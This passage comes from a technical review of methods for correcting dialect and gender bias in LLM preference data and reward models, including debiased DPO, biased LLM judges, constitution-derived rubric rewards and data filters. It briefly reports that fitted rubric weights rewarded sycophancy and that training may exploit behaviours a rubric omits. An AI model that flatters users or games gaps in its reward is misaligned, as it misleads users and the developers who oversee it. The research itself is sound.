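The weight w matters when different models wrote the human-labeled and machine-labeled responses. It compares how likely each model is to write the two responses in a pair. If the model behind the machine-labeled set is twice as likely as the other model to write one response and equally likely to write the second, the pair counts double.

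The precision of the correction depends on the size of the human-labeled sample. In this example, the 15-point correction has a margin of error of about 3 points with 500 pairs, but about 10 with only 50. If dialect pairs are rare, the developer has to label extra ones and reduce their weight in proportion, as in a validation sample.

A better scorer needs fewer human labels. Xia and colleagues prove a bound on how far the policy falls short of the best one. The part of the bound that depends on human labels stays the same if the disagreement rate and the number of human labels both halve.

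In most of their experiments, they flipped 40% of the labels in a dataset at random and then restored the correct label on 20% of the pairs. The table shows the trained policies' win rates. For summarization and dialogue, the win rates are from the less random of two sampling settings. The opponent differs between tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Task | Ordinary DPO, mixed labels | Debiased DPO | Ordinary DPO, all labels correct |
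|---|---|---|---|
| Positive movie reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summarization | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak AI annotator | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

Debiased DPO recovered most of the lost performance in each task. But the first three rows test label noise, because the flips did not depend on the content of the responses. The last row is closer to a test of bias. A small Qwen model supplied the machine labels, a larger one took the place of human labelers, and the two agreed on 62% of pairs. The larger model also judged the results.

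Xia and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the human labels alone, so the table does not show how much the machine labels contributed. The policies were also small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

The same correction helped less with IPO, a related training method. On summarization, it raised the win rate from 66.2% to 71.7%, but an existing variant of IPO reached 73.1%. For image generators, *DeDPO* (2026) reports that a similar correction matched or exceeded the results of training entirely on human labels.

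All of these methods correct toward the human labels, so any bias in those labels remains, and the correction can add bias the scorer didn't have. Suppose a scorer chooses the dialect reply 60% of the time, as AAE speakers would, but the raters who label the 500 pairs misread the dialect and choose it only 45% of the time. Debiased DPO would then remove the scorer's correct judgments and train the policy on the raters' mistake.

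A judge's bias also depends on which pairs the developer chooses to label. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, show that a judge calibrated on one set of pairs can be biased on another. For example, a judge might underrate dialect replies to casual questions and overrate dialect replies to formal ones by the same amount. These errors cancel out if the calibration set has an even mix of questions, but the judge will underrate dialect replies overall if the developer then selects mostly casual questions.

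Their method estimates people's preferences and the judge's deviations together. It selects pairs that help separate the two, prioritizing those that affect the policy most. In tests with 17 judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, it reduced an estimate of the policy's shortfall by 29.1% compared with a design that ignored the judge's deviations when choosing pairs. The method can do worse than that design if the developer's model of the deviations is poor.

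### Restricting what the reward can learn

An ordinary reward model can learn almost any pattern in its preference pairs, including a prejudice. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) limits these patterns by building the reward from a fixed list of behaviors. The researchers used an LLM to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 rubric items, such as overstating certainty or giving overly harsh feedback, and used 89 of them in their experiments. An LLM judge scores each response on every item, and the reward is a weighted sum of these scores, with weights fitted to rankings of responses.

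They tested whether this limits the spread of gender bias by having models recommend one of two jobs to a person. Women held at least 90% of the positions in one job and at most 10% in the other. Each description of a person appeared once with a woman's name and once with a man's. For 200 descriptions, the model about to be trained chose the better recommendation for each name, which gave 400 preference pairs. Depending on the model, 52% to 58% of the chosen recommendations matched the gender stereotype.

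The researchers then deliberately biased the labels by flipping each preference that went against the stereotype with probability q, which ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. At q = 1, the stereotypical recommendation won every pair. At each value of q, they fine-tuned five standard reward models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and refitted the rubric weights. Each reward model then chose between recommendations for 1,000 new descriptions with both names, and the researchers trained a separate policy on each set of choices.

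They tested the policies on 200 more job descriptions. They also asked for movie recommendations, using 100 pairs of films in which women had rated one more favorably and men the other. A policy that ignored the person's name would match the stereotype 50% of the time.

With standard reward models, the share of stereotypical job recommendations rose substantially as q increased. The bias also spread to movie recommendations, although the biased labels concerned only jobs. With rubric rewards, the shares changed little at any level of q. Results were similar for all three base models (GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B).

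With the standard reward models, only the labels changed between levels of q, so these results are direct evidence that biased preference labels can change how a modern chat model behaves. But the bias was artificial, and the policies learned by imitating selected responses rather than through reinforcement learning.

The rubric's resistance comes partly from how it measures discrimination. The judge obtains a new response to the same prompt without the demographic information and checks whether the recommendation changes. The item records whether gender changed the recommendation, but not whether the recommendation fits a stereotype, so no weight on it can directly favor stereotypical recommendations. Other items could still favor them if those items' scores correlated with the stereotype. The researchers also fitted a version in which undesirable behaviors could not have positive weights.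 It gave similar results, so the choice of items seems to matter more than this constraint.

However, the comparison favored the rubric. The standard reward models were trained on all 400 job pairs, while the rubric weights were based on 200 of those pairs and 600 unaltered rankings from tests of other behaviors. Some of the rubric's resistance may come from this additional data, and training a standard reward model on the same mixture would show how much.

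The experiment also biased only the preferences, not the scores on the rubric items. If the judge itself is biased, the reward inherits the error. Suppose clarity has a weight of 0.3 and professional tone a weight of 0.2, and the judge scores an AAE reply one point too low on clarity and half a point too low on tone. The reward is then too low by:

0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.40

This happens even if every preference label is fair. The concern is realistic because the models that Kondapally and colleagues tested rated AAE tweets as less articulate. In Gaebler and colleagues' experiments, the model being trained also scored the items and ranked the responses, so the same bias could have affected both the scores and the weights.

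The rubric weights that Gaebler and colleagues fitted to Gemma's rankings rewarded sycophancy, although the constitution discourages it. The researchers could see this in the weights and added a penalty. The trained models' ratings of a text then depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. The researchers attribute part of the remaining dependence to imprecise scoring. If the judge gives the more sycophantic response a lower sycophancy score, even a heavy penalty favors that response. They suggest averaging several scores, which would reduce random errors but not a consistent bias.

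A rubric makes a biased judge easier to diagnose. A developer can score both halves of many dialect pairs on every item, find the items with a gap, and reword them, reduce their weights or drop them. This requires a lot of scoring, about 2.35 million item scores for Gemma alone. The developer also cannot control behaviors missing from the rubric, and training may exploit them.

### Filters and other controls

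Filters remove suspect training examples instead of correcting them. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* compares relabeling with two filters that each kept a third of the tweets. AFLite discards tweets whose labels simple classifiers easily predict, on the theory that such tweets contain superficial cues. DataMaps-Hard keeps the tweets on which a model has low confidence in the recorded label during training.

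| Training data | Non-toxic AAE tweets flagged | Black authors' tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| AFLite | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% |
| DataMaps-Hard | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Relabeled | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

AFLite did not reduce false positives on AAE. DataMaps-Hard did, but it lowered the flag rate proportionally more for white authors, so the ratio between the two groups' flag rates rose from 1.74 to 1.84. Relabeling reduced false positives and lowered the ratio to 1.53.

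The researchers also tried to stop a classifier from relying on swear words. They trained a simple model on the swear words alone, then trained the main classifier alongside it so that the classifier would learn from other features. Among non-toxic tweets with swear words, the share flagged as toxic fell from 65% to 44%, but overall accuracy also fell, from 94.2% to 89.7%.

A developer can limit how much the two responses in a preference pair differ, as the LLM-jp-4 team did for length. A similar rule could remove every pair in which one response is in AAE and the other is in standard English, so that the model could not learn from direct comparisons that standard English is preferred. The rule would not help if the judge makes more mistakes whenever the prompt is in AAE, and it requires a dialect detector, which will also make errors.

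If the scorer for an attribute fails validation, the developer can drop the attribute. This is easy to justify for humor, where the worst result is a less amusing assistant, but dropping toxicity could leave harmful replies unpenalized. A compromise is to penalize only replies that score above a high cutoff, such as 0.90. The laundry reply, mistakenly scored at 0.70, would then escape the penalty, but "I saw his ass yesterday", which Perspective scored at 95%, would still be penalized.

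Dropping one attribute from the total score can also expose errors in the other attributes' scores that it had partly canceled, so the developer should validate the new total as well as the individual scores.

### Choosing between the remedies

| Remedy | What it needs | Best result in tests | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group raters | Raters from each affected group | Better match with in-group labels | Disagreement within the group |
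| Relabeling | Reliable translations or AAE speakers | False positives on AAE fell from 16.8% to 12.7% | Errors in the translations and the checking classifier |
| Counterfactual fine-tuning | Dialect pairs and a trainable scorer | Smaller gaps on about half of the traits when rated alone | Larger gaps on most traits side by side |
| Activation steering | Dialect pairs and access to activations | Up to 14 points more agreement across dialects | Different labels for at least 14% of pairs |
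| Debiased DPO | A small set of trusted human labels | Close to training on correct labels, mostly with random errors | Bias in the human labels |
| Rubric rewards | A broad rubric and many item scores | Little spread of injected gender bias | Bias in the item scores and missing behaviors |
| Filters | A way to identify suspect examples | False positives on AAE fell from 16.8% to 13.7% | Bias in the examples that remain |

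The right correction depends on where the error began. If annotators misread a dialect, debiased DPO with labels from similar annotators will reproduce the problem, so the developer needs different raters first. If the human labels are sound but an LLM judge penalizes the dialect, the human labels can correct the loss directly. A rubric is most useful when the preference labels are suspect but the judge scores individual behaviors fairly.

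Several remedies can use the same AAE speakers' labels, but the developer should keep some of those labels out of training. With 1,000 labeled dialect pairs, for example, the developer could use 500 to correct the loss and the other 500 to test whether the trained policy now ranks dialect replies as AAE speakers do. If the developer used all 1,000 for the correction, a good result on the same pairs might only mean that the policy had fitted them.
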